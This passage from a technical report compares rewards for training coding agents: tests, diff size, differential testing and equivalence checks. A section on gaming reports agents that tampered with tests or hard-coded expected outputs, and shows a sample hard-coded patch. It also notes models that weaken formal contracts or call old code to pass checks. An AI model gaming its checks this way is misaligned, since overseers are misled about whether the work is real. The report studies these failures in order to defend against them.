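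Xu and colleagues describe a similar case from pandas. A patch had to add deprecation warnings to three internal classes, remove those classes from a public namespace, and keep an existing function working. The first patch added the warnings but left the namespace wrong and broke the function. The second got the namespace and the function right but missed the warnings. Because the suite tests the warnings once per class, the first patch passed seven of nine tests and the second passed six. The first patch therefore had the higher pass rate even though it broke existing behavior. *CodeLift* scored the first patch 0.375 and the second 0.625.

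The method also scores intermediate versions of the code, which it saves whenever the agent runs tests. In a NumPy task, an agent made a correct repair that passed all eight tests, then rewrote it, which made five of them fail. *CodeLift* rewarded the repair and penalized the rewrite, whereas scoring only the final patch would have penalized everything the agent did, including the repair.

The table gives single-attempt success rates for Qwen3-30B, the model used in the main experiment. SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark, in which changes often span several files.

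| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, Python tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.00% | 12.17% |
| All-or-nothing | 34.63% | 16.54% |
| Harmonic mean | 34.45% | 16.92% |
| *CodeLift* | 38.30% | 20.16% |

Each reward had only one training run with this model, so some of the difference could be luck. However, *CodeLift* also beat the all-or-nothing reward with a second model and training set.

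These results measure solved issues more than preservation. With *CodeLift*, the average penalty for a net loss was 1.08 times the reward for a net gain, so a regression counts for about as much as an equal amount of progress. Rare regressions can count for less. If attempts fall into five groups and only one group breaks a test, that test gets a quarter of the weight of a test that four groups fail. Someone who cares more about preservation than completion could keep these weights for the fail-to-pass tests and give zero reward to any attempt that causes a regression.

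### Groups in which every output scores the same

If 5% of a model's edits break something that the tests can detect, a group of eight attempts has about a 66% chance (0.95^8) of containing no such edit. All eight attempts then get the same preservation reward, so it can't be used to favor one over another. If only 1% of edits break something, the chance is 92%. Unintended changes are much rarer than failures to do the task, so a reward based on both will mostly teach the model to do the task.

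Partial credit reduces the number of ties. In the main *CodeLift* experiment, an average of 75.1% of groups gave some signal with partial credit, compared with 47.9% with the all-or-nothing reward. More sensitive tests also reduce ties, as the 20 added inputs do for Patch A. So does choosing tasks on which models often cause side effects.

Another approach is to discard tied groups and sample more. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* while training a model to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. As the model improved, more groups were entirely correct, and from about step 150 each training step took noticeably longer. Adjusting the number of samples based on the recent share of useful groups made training 1.25 times as fast overall. Discarding ties avoids useless updates, but it cannot reward the model for preserving existing behavior if the tests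 don't check for it.

KAT-Coder-V2.5 uses PPO, an older method that does not compare attempts within a group. Instead, a second network predicts the reward, and training reinforces whatever does better than predicted. A run can therefore provide a training signal even if every attempt at the task gets the same score.

### Unstable tests and faulty environments

Under an any-regression rule, the flaky suite from the earlier calculation, which makes 39% of harmless edits look broken, would give 39% of correct patches a reward of zero. A reward based on the pass rate would barely change, since one spurious failure among 1,000 tests lowers it by only 0.001. Strict rewards therefore need less flaky tests, and the remedies are the same as for checking a single edit.

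Faults in the machines that run the tests can also disrupt training. When training crashed or improved slowly, the KwaiKAT Team spent considerable effort adjusting the learning algorithm. An audit then showed that about 16% of the sampled runs had at least one fault in the sandbox, the isolated system in which the agent works. Nearly full disks caused timeouts that invalidated 6% to 7% of runs. Incorrect environment variables corrupted the test results of another 6% to 7%, in effect reversing their rewards. After repairs, the overall error rate fell below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often.

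Faults that affect single runs are the most harmful. If a server outage makes all eight attempts fail, they receive the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. If the outage affects only one attempt, a correct patch may score below an incorrect one. It is better to mark a run as invalid when the sandbox fails than to score it zero.

Some environments finish without reporting an error even though they never run the intended tests. KwaiKAT's build system accepts an environment only if it finds more than 90% of the expected tests and gets the same results on repeated runs.

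### Models that game the tests

Among runs that passed their tests, the KwaiKAT Team found some in which the agent had tampered with the tests or hard-coded the expected behavior. Restoring the original test files before grading stops the tampering. Hard-coding is more difficult to detect, because the patch changes only the program itself:

```python
def total(prices, discount=0):
    if (prices, discount) == ([10.5, 0.25], 0.25):
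        return 8.06
    return sum(prices) * (1 - discount)
```

This patch passes the invoice task's fail-to-pass test and all 23 pass-to-pass tests. A preservation check cannot detect the problem because the patch preserves almost everything. A second fail-to-pass input, withheld from the model, exposes it.

Hidden tests are therefore the main safeguard. Tang and colleagues hide from the Fixer all the tests used to compute its reward, except the one it has to fix. *CodeLift* lets the agent run the tests in the repository but keeps the additional grading tests and scripts outside the repository. An agent may also try to find the official solution instead of writing one, so Xu and colleagues disabled network access and replaced each project's version history with a single commit.

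In a migration, an agent can copy the original implementation into the new project. Similarly, new code could pass differential tests by calling the old version, so the old version should run where the new code cannot reach it.

A hidden test suite can still miss behavior changes. The suite in *SWE Refactor Bench* has 130,118 checks, or about 6,500 per task, and the migrating agents never saw it. Hong and colleagues then gave six other agents an hour each to find a behavior that the original had and the migrated version lacked. A difference counted only if a test for it passed on the original and failed repeatedly on the migrated version. The agents found such a difference in 60 of the 88 runs that had passed every earlier check. A reward based on the fixed suite would have given all 60 runs the maximum score.

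During training, the Auditor writes new tests that can close some of these gaps. Tang and colleagues reward it only if a reference solution confirms the test's expected output, because otherwise it could earn reward by writing tests with wrong answers. The Fixer's reward comes only from the trusted hidden tests, so a wrong test from the Auditor can mislead the Fixer but cannot directly lower its score.

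Formal proofs do not remove the problem, because a model that writes both the code and the contract can make the proof easier by weakening the contract. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training on Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It warns that a rising reward may come partly from outputs that change what the verifier has to prove but still pass the checks against cheating.

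### Equivalence checks in training

The most developed example comes from hardware design, where Zhu, Huang and colleagues used one automatic check both to choose training tasks and to reward the model. They took Verilog code from GitHub, had a language model describe it in words, and had another model write new code from the description. If the new code behaved like the original, the description was probably accurate, so they kept the pair for reinforcement learning. About 3,100 tasks remained after they removed those that were too easy. During training, an answer earned a reward of 1 if it had the right format and behaved like the original circuit, and 0 otherwise.

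In this report's terms, this is differential testing against a reference. The paper calls it equivalence checking, but it only samples inputs, so it does not prove that the circuits are equivalent. For a circuit without memory, the tool runs 100 sequences of 1,000 random inputs and compares every output. For a circuit with memory, it also tries different combinations of reset signals. With 32 simulations in parallel, it checks 15 circuits per second, which is easily fast enough for a reward.

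The check also rarely rejects correct circuits. When Zhu, Huang and colleagues compared reference circuits with themselves, it wrongly rejected 0.3%, compared with 7.6% for tests written by a language model. But it caught only 65% of the subtle errors that a model had inserted into circuits with memory, so about a third of such errors would earn full reward. Reinforcement learning with this reward still raised the success rate on one benchmark from 57.4% to 72.9%.

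This method depends on having a reference. For many edits there is only the old code, which lacks the requested behavior.

Compiler optimization is an exception, because the program's results should not change at all. *LLM-VeriOpt* (2026) describes training a small model with GRPO to optimize code in LLVM's intermediate language. Part of the reward comes from Alive2, which checks whether the new code is equivalent to the old. Unoptimized code also passes this check, so equivalence cannot be the whole reward.

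A short literature search found no published training run on requested edits to ordinary software that uses differential testing of the old code against the new code as a reward. The search did not cover training on GPU kernels or translation between programming languages, where the comparison would be natural because behavior should stay the same.

Such a reward would not be hard to build from existing parts:

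```python
def reward(new, task):
    if not passes(new, task.fail_to_pass):
        return 0.0
    for call, old_result in task.preserved:
        if observe(new, call) != old_result:
            return 0.0
    return 1.0
```

Here `task.preserved` holds calls whose behavior the request should not change, along with their results from the old code. Generating these calls is slow, so it happens once per task, before training. At 16 minutes per task, the 4,455 tasks in the main *CodeLift* experiment would take about 1,200 machine hours, compared with the 27,300 needed to generate tests for every patch.

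However, calls chosen in advance cannot be adapted to a particular patch. If nobody thought to test the empty string, Patch A would keep earning full marks. A reasonable compromise is to periodically run a slower, targeted search on a sample of the highest-scoring patches, and to add to the task's list any call that exposes an unintended change.

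## How behavior checks compare with diff size as a training signal

Measuring diff size requires only the old and new text, while the checks in the previous section require running or analyzing the code. Researchers have trained several models to make smaller edits, partly in the hope that models that change less text will also break less.

### What diff size offers

Computing an edit distance between two short files takes milliseconds. At ten milliseconds each, the 102,400 edits in the earlier comparison would take about 17 minutes, compared with about 470 machine hours for running existing tests. The result is the same on every run, so it avoids the problem of flaky tests. Diff size can also be measured for projects that can't be built.

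Diff size also provides a graded signal. Eight patches that all pass every test will nearly always differ in size, so a reward that includes size can still rank them.

Some training rewards compare text without running any code. *SWE-RL* (2025) describes a reward for fixing software issues that scores the similarity between the model's patch and the developers' patch from 0 to 1. This reward measures closeness to a known answer rather than size, but it has the same practical advantages as diff size. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends running the code when patches can be tested and using similarity when they can't. Patches for security flaws often can't be tested.

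The time saved can be smaller than these figures suggest, because the model also has to write each patch. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, trained diffusion models to write short programs and replaced the tests with a static checker. The time per attempt fell only from 29.3 to 26.5 seconds. A project with a slow test suite would save much more.

Diff size also cannot be the whole reward, because making no edit would score highest. Most designs therefore combine it with tests, which require building the project, even though measuring diff size alone does not.

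The best evidence for diff size concerns code review. Zhu, Lim and Kan showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of patches that repaired the same program. Where a majority agreed, they found the patch with the smaller edit distance easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. Diff size is therefore a good measure if the goal is patches that people can review quickly. But it measures text, and these results don't show whether it also reduces unintended behavior changes.

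### A reward that prefers Patch A

Zhu, Lim and Kan trained models to repair small programs using a reward that combines tests with edit size. Let C be the broken program, G the known minimal repair and M the model's repair. The distance d is the token edit distance between two programs, divided by the number of tokens in the longer one. The reward is then:

```text
e = d(M, C) - d(G, C)
r = 0.1 - e    if the repair passes every test
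r = -0.2       otherwise
```

The value e is the *excess edit distance*, the amount by which the model's edit is larger than the minimal one.

In the invoice module, C is the old code, G is the one-line rounding patch, and an added test checks for 8.06. Suppose e is 0.05 for Patch A and 0.25 for Patch B. These values are illustrative, but counting the module's tokens by hand gives a similar gap. The table adds three other attempts.

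| Attempt | Unintended behavior change | e | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line patch | none | 0 | 0.10 |
| Patch A | blank price counts as zero | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Patch B | none | 0.25 | -0.15 |
| Longer harmless rewrite | none | 0.35 | -0.25 |
| Patch that fails a test | varies | any | -0.20 |

The average score is -0.09, so training on this group would reinforce Patch A and discourage Patch B. The only patch in the group that gives away items scores second best.

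The longer rewrite does everything the instruction asked but scores below the patch that fails, as does any passing repair with e above 0.3. On the study's benchmark, GPT-5.4's passing repairs had an average e of 0.33 or 0.39, depending on the reasoning setting, so its average passing repair would have scored below a failing one.

The reward ranks the one-line patch first, and a model that often produces such patches will learn to prefer them. But a model can also reduce the penalty by writing the same unintended change more briefly. The version of Patch A that adds only `or 0` to an existing line has an e of about 0.03, so it would earn about 0.07.

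A test with an empty string would lower Patch A's reward to -0.2. Without that test, no weighting of edit size can put Patch B ahead, because Patch A is the smaller edit.

On whole repositories, penalizing diff size may mostly affect files that don't affect the running program. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* suggests that reinforcement learning could reward smaller patches. It finds that unneeded code is mostly part of the fix rather than leftover debugging code. But most of the extra edits it found on SWE-bench Verified were to test files, so penalizing the whole diff would discourage agents from writing tests. Counting only changes to program code avoids this.

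### What training on edit size achieved

To measure over-editing, Zhu and colleagues needed tasks with a known smallest fix. They took 400 Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark and put one or two small faults into each reference solution, such as a reversed comparison or an off-by-one index. They kept a task only if the faulty program failed its tests. The functions average about ten lines, and half of the minimal repairs change a single token.

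Strong models often made much larger edits than needed. In one task, changing one line was enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4 also passed them, but it deleted five lines and added 60, including input validation and handling for missing values. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting repaired 82.3% of the programs with an average excess distance of 0.299, while Claude Opus 4.7 without reasoning repaired 91.8% with an average of 0.070.

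A change to the prompt removes part of this excess without any training. When the researchers added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the prompt, the average excess distance across 50 combinations of model and settings fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the success rate rose by 2.3 percentage points.

The training experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 4,141 programs with one to ten faults each. The model made 16 attempts at each program. The table compares rewards on 400 test programs with kinds of faults that did not appear in training. Pass@1 is the share of programs the model repaired in one attempt, and the excess distance is calculated only for successful repairs.

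| Reward | Pass@1 | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.735 | 0.189 |
| Edit size only | 0.775 | 0.070 |
| Edit size and code complexity | 0.770 | 0.151 |
| Full reward (correctness and edit size) | 0.782 | 0.050 |

Adding edit size to the correctness reward cut the excess distance by almost three quarters. The 4.7-point rise in Pass@1 is less certain, since on 400 programs it could be partly due to chance, but there is no sign that the model repaired fewer programs by making smaller edits.

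The result for edit size alone is surprising, because a model could minimize the edit by returning the broken program unchanged. That training run probably kept the penalty for failed repairs. Zhu and colleagues attribute the run's success mainly to the dataset, which was built so that a correct solution is a small edit. Requests for new features don't have this property, so the result is weak evidence of how well edit size would work for them.

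The training method also mattered. Supervised fine-tuning on the minimal repairs reached 93.2% on familiar kinds of faults but only 45.8% on new ones, and it lowered the model's score on a general coding benchmark by 14.9 points. Reinforcement learning raised that benchmark score slightly.

The preference for small edits carried over to real faults in Java programs. The 4-billion-parameter model's excess distance fell from 0.114 before training to 0.060 after, while its success rate stayed about the same, at 7.4% before and 7.0% after. With so few successful repairs, these results don't show that the preference helps fix more bugs.

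### How far large diffs and changed behavior overlap

Zhu and colleagues also examined what the extra code did by collecting 530 passing repairs from five leading models, each with an excess distance of at least 0.5, and having GPT-5.5 label them. It labeled 34.7% of them as *contract drift*, a change to the function's outputs, its side effects or the data it modifies. For example, one function was supposed to write CPU measurements to a file with one record per line, but GPT-5.5's own repair wrote them as a single JSON array. The tests passed, but a program that read the file line by line would break.

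This is direct evidence that large edits can contain behavior changes that tests miss. But the percentage is rough, because a model assigned the labels by reading the diffs, without running the code. When five models labeled the same sample, they agreed less about contract drift than about any other category (a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The 530 repairs cannot show whether smaller edits are safer, but a second round of labeling covered all 8,195 passing repairs. The share with contract drift was 1.6% for repairs no larger than the minimal one, 17.9% for an excess of up to 0.1, 29.3% up to 0.3, 32.9% up to 0.5 and 36.4% above that. From these figures we can calculate how well edit size would work as a detector of contract drift:

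| Repairs flagged | Number flagged | Flagged repairs with drift | Share of all drift found |
|---|---|---|---|
| e of 0.5 or more | 530 | 36% | 12% |
| e above 0.3 | 2,036 | 34% | 43% |
| e above 0.1 | 4,119 | 32% | 81% |
| e above 0 | 5,551 | 28% | 97% |

About a fifth of passing repairs had the label, so even a high threshold does less than twice as well as flagging repairs at random. This reward scores repairs with an excess of 0.3 or less above a failure, and those repairs contain more than half of the drift.

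The risk rises steeply for small excesses and then levels off. Cutting a repair's excess from 0.6 to 0.2 should therefore help only a little, while bringing it close to zero should help a lot. Training brought the average down to 0.050. However, many of the faults in this benchmark are single tokens, so a repair with no excess is often identical to the reference, whereas a small patch in an ordinary edit can be wrong in more ways.

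In a separate audit, one person examined 100 passing repairs with high excess distance to see whether the extra text was needed. They judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. A size penalty would wrongly punish the valid alternatives. The audit did not cover whether the unnecessary edits changed behavior, and many probably did not, as in Patch B.

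The largest gap is that nobody labeled the trained models' repairs. Training made the models' edits smaller, but the study does not report whether contract drift became rarer. It also did not compare the repaired programs with the reference solutions on new inputs.

### Penalizing size only after the model succeeds

A fixed penalty on patch size can discourage a model from attempting difficult repairs. *BoostAPR* (2026) describes a training score that subtracts a capped penalty for long patches, so a necessary long patch loses only a limited amount.

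*QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the size penalty only to correct repairs, and only when enough of the attempts at the same program are correct. The penalty compares each correct repair with the others for that program, so the reward needs no reference patch. Training with a correctness-only reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on Verilog circuits from 57% to 68%, but the share of its attempts that were both correct and no larger than the reference fix fell from 37% to 8%. With the size penalty, both figures were about 68%.

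Ke and colleagues present a large rewrite of a function that converts text to the nearest integer as an example of what over-editing destroys. They say the rewrite no longer accounts for empty strings. The faulty original has a branch for them, but it passes the text to `float` first, so an empty string raises an error in both versions. The rewrite wrongly rounds -14.5 to -14 instead of -15, but so does the original. Someone reading the diff would think the rewrite had lost behavior, but running both versions would not confirm this.

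### Multiplying edit size by test results

*CROCODIL*, a training method by Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, has a separate term for existing behavior. It grew out of the observation that models tend to make larger edits to code that another model wrote. The tasks come from pull requests to Rust projects. A model rewrites the original function in its own style, and then another model applies the change from the pull request. The reward is the product of two numbers:

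```text
R      = R_sim × R_exec
R_sim  = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × D_model / D_developer)
R_exec = 0.2 × build + 0.4 × old_tests + 0.4 × new_tests
D      = (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1)
```

Here `build` is 1 if the code compiles and 0 if not, `old_tests` is the share of previously passing tests that still pass, and `new_tests` is the share of previously failing tests that now pass. D_developer comes from the developer's own edit and is an estimate of how much change the task needs.

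Multiplying R_exec by R_sim gives a small edit a score of zero if it does not build and breaks everything, but it does not remove the advantage of making no edit. An unedited function scores almost 0.6, because its R_exec is 0.6 and its R_sim is almost 1. A perfect edit of the same size as the developer's scores 0.75, but a perfect edit scores less than 0.6 if its D is just over twice the developer's. This takes only about 1.4 times as many changed characters and lines, so a correct but slightly long edit can score less than no edit.

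The formula also penalizes regressions only lightly. If an otherwise perfect edit breaks one of 20 old tests, it loses 2% of its reward, about as much as it would lose for changing 4% more characters and lines. Tang and colleagues give zero reward for any regression.

Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B, a small open model, on 355 tasks. The table shows the results before and after training. Edit size is scaled for each task, so that 0 is the smallest edit made by any of seven models or model variants and 1 is the largest.

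| Who wrote the function | Edit size, all tasks | Edit size, both pass | Tasks with every test passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.54 → 0.20 | 0.31 → 0.22 | 16.9% → 19.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.54 → 0.22 | 0.35 → 0.22 | 16.2% → 18.4% |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 0.51 → 0.24 | 0.24 → 0.14 | 20.0% → 25.3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.45 → 0.15 | 0.34 → 0.25 | 12.4% → 20.9% |
| Olmo3 7B itself | 0.47 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.02 | 24.1% → 20.3% |

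The edits became smaller and the share that passed the tests usually rose, although it fell on code the model had written itself. The third column covers only tasks that the model solved both before and after training (ten or fewer in the last row). On functions by the other four models, edit size fell much less on these tasks than on all tasks, so part of the overall reduction comes from edits that were wrong or incomplete.

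Some of those edits were empty. The trained model returned the function unchanged in 19.94% of its outputs, which fits the high score for doing nothing. It also tended to skip changes that looked minor, especially renaming something throughout a function. In one task, it should have replaced one error type with another, but it kept the old type and made an unrequested change that caused the function to skip an additional character. The untrained model made the replacement correctly.

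These results do not show which part of the reward helped. Zhong and colleagues compared the trained model with the untrained one and with a prompt requiring minimal edits, but not with a model trained only on the execution reward (R_exec). That reward could explain all of the gain in test results.

They also measured preservation only with the tests they had collected. These tests execute an average of 87.9% of the lines in the developer's edited function. But Patch A's `or 0` version passes even with full coverage, so fewer failed tests don't necessarily mean fewer behavior changes overall.

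### Comparing the output with a known result

Comparing text can be nearly as strict as checking behavior when a task has only one correct result. In *AiXapply*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a model for such a task, merging a short code snippet into a complete file. Another model has already decided what to change, so the merge should make that change and leave the rest of the file exactly as it was.

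The basic reward is 1 if the output matches the expected file and 0 otherwise. For program code, the comparison ignores whitespace and requires all other tokens to match. The version that Jiang and colleagues deployed gives partial credit:

```text
R = max(0, 1 - 0.25 × patch_errors - 0.35 × side_effects)
```

Patch errors and side effects are both counted in lines. A patch error is a wrong line inside the region that should change, and a side effect is a changed line outside it. The reward falls to zero at three side effects or four patch errors.

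If the snippet contained only the rounded `return` line of `total`, Patch A would have two side effects and score 0.3. Patch B would score 0 because it changes more lines outside `total`. Edit distance ranks the patches in the same order, but the ranking is less of a problem here because only an exact match earns the full reward, and neither patch is an exact match.

The deployed 4-billion-parameter model matched the expected file in 93.8% of 1,637 test cases, up from 65.1% before training. A second copy, trained only by supervised fine-tuning on the correct files, matched it in 94.4%.

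Side effects made up a smaller share of the errors after reinforcement learning (36.19%) than after fine-tuning (41.75%), but Jiang and colleagues warn that this does not prove there were fewer of them. The percentages imply about 38 such errors for each trained model, compared with about 320 for the untrained model. Both methods greatly reduced side effects, but the heavier penalty gave reinforcement learning no visible advantage. In a small test with very long files, reinforcement learning did worse, with about 14 such errors in 51 cases compared with 7 for fine-tuning.

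An exact match is much stronger evidence than a small distance. If the expected file is right and the output has the same tokens, there is almost no room for an unintended change. The exception is Python code compared without whitespace, because moving a line out of a loop can change only its indentation. An exact-match comparison can also reject a different solution that behaves identically, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Most requests have many correct solutions, so this reward would not suit them.

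### The signals side by side

The table compares the signals as parts of a reward. The costs are rough and depend on the project.

| Signal | Cost per edit | Graded | False penalties | Missed changes | Reference needed | Ways to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff size | milliseconds | yes | long but harmless edits | short harmful edits | a minimal or typical fix, in some designs | edit nothing, or write changes more briefly |
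| Match with known text | milliseconds | by line, if wanted | other correct solutions | very few, if the text is right | the exact result | obtain the answer |
| Existing tests | seconds to an hour | by share passed | flaky or obsolete tests | untested inputs | expected results in the tests | tamper with tests or hard-code answers |
| Interface comparison | seconds | barely | requested interface changes | anything behind an unchanged signature | old code | hide changes behind old signatures |
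| Differential testing | seconds to minutes | by share of inputs | requested differences | inputs nobody generates | old code and a list of allowed changes | call the old code |
| Equivalence checking | seconds, or no answer | no | edits it cannot analyze | behavior outside its model | old code and stated conditions | avoid analysis or weaken the conditions |

Diff size and existing tests make different errors, which is a reason to combine them. The tests don't distinguish Patch A from Patch B, and diff size ranks them in the wrong order. But when every attempt in a group passes the tests, diff size supplies the entire training signal. As the model gets better at passing the tests, its training therefore depends more on diff size, which is the least informative measure of behavior.

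### The comparison nobody seems to have made

The most informative experiment would train copies of one model with different rewards and use differential testing to count the unintended changes each copy makes. A short literature search found no study that does this. Zhu and colleagues, Ke and colleagues, and Zhong and colleagues judge behavior with fixed tests, and Jiang and colleagues compare text. It is therefore unknown whether training for smaller diffs reduces changes that the tests miss.

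The tools for such a study exist. The benchmark by Zhu and colleagues would be a convenient starting point because every task has a correct reference program. A fuzzer could run each repair and its reference on the same inputs, and any difference in behavior on a valid input would be unintended. For edits to whole projects, the test generator by Hu and colleagues could find the differences, but someone would still have to judge which ones the request allows.

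The study would need to train at least three copies of a model: one rewarded on tests alone, one on tests and diff size, and one on tests and a set of calls whose results should not change. A copy without this training, told to preserve the original code, would show how much a prompt achieves by itself. The evaluation should use inputs generated separately from the training inputs, since a model may learn to preserve only the behavior that earns reward.

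It should also report completion rates and compare the copies on tasks they all complete. Otherwise, a copy that attempts only easy edits could look the safest.

The number of tasks matters too. One copy could make an unintended change in 10% of its completed edits and another in 7%. If the edits are independent, a study would need about 1,350 completed edits from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A study with one attempt at each of 400 tasks would probably miss it.
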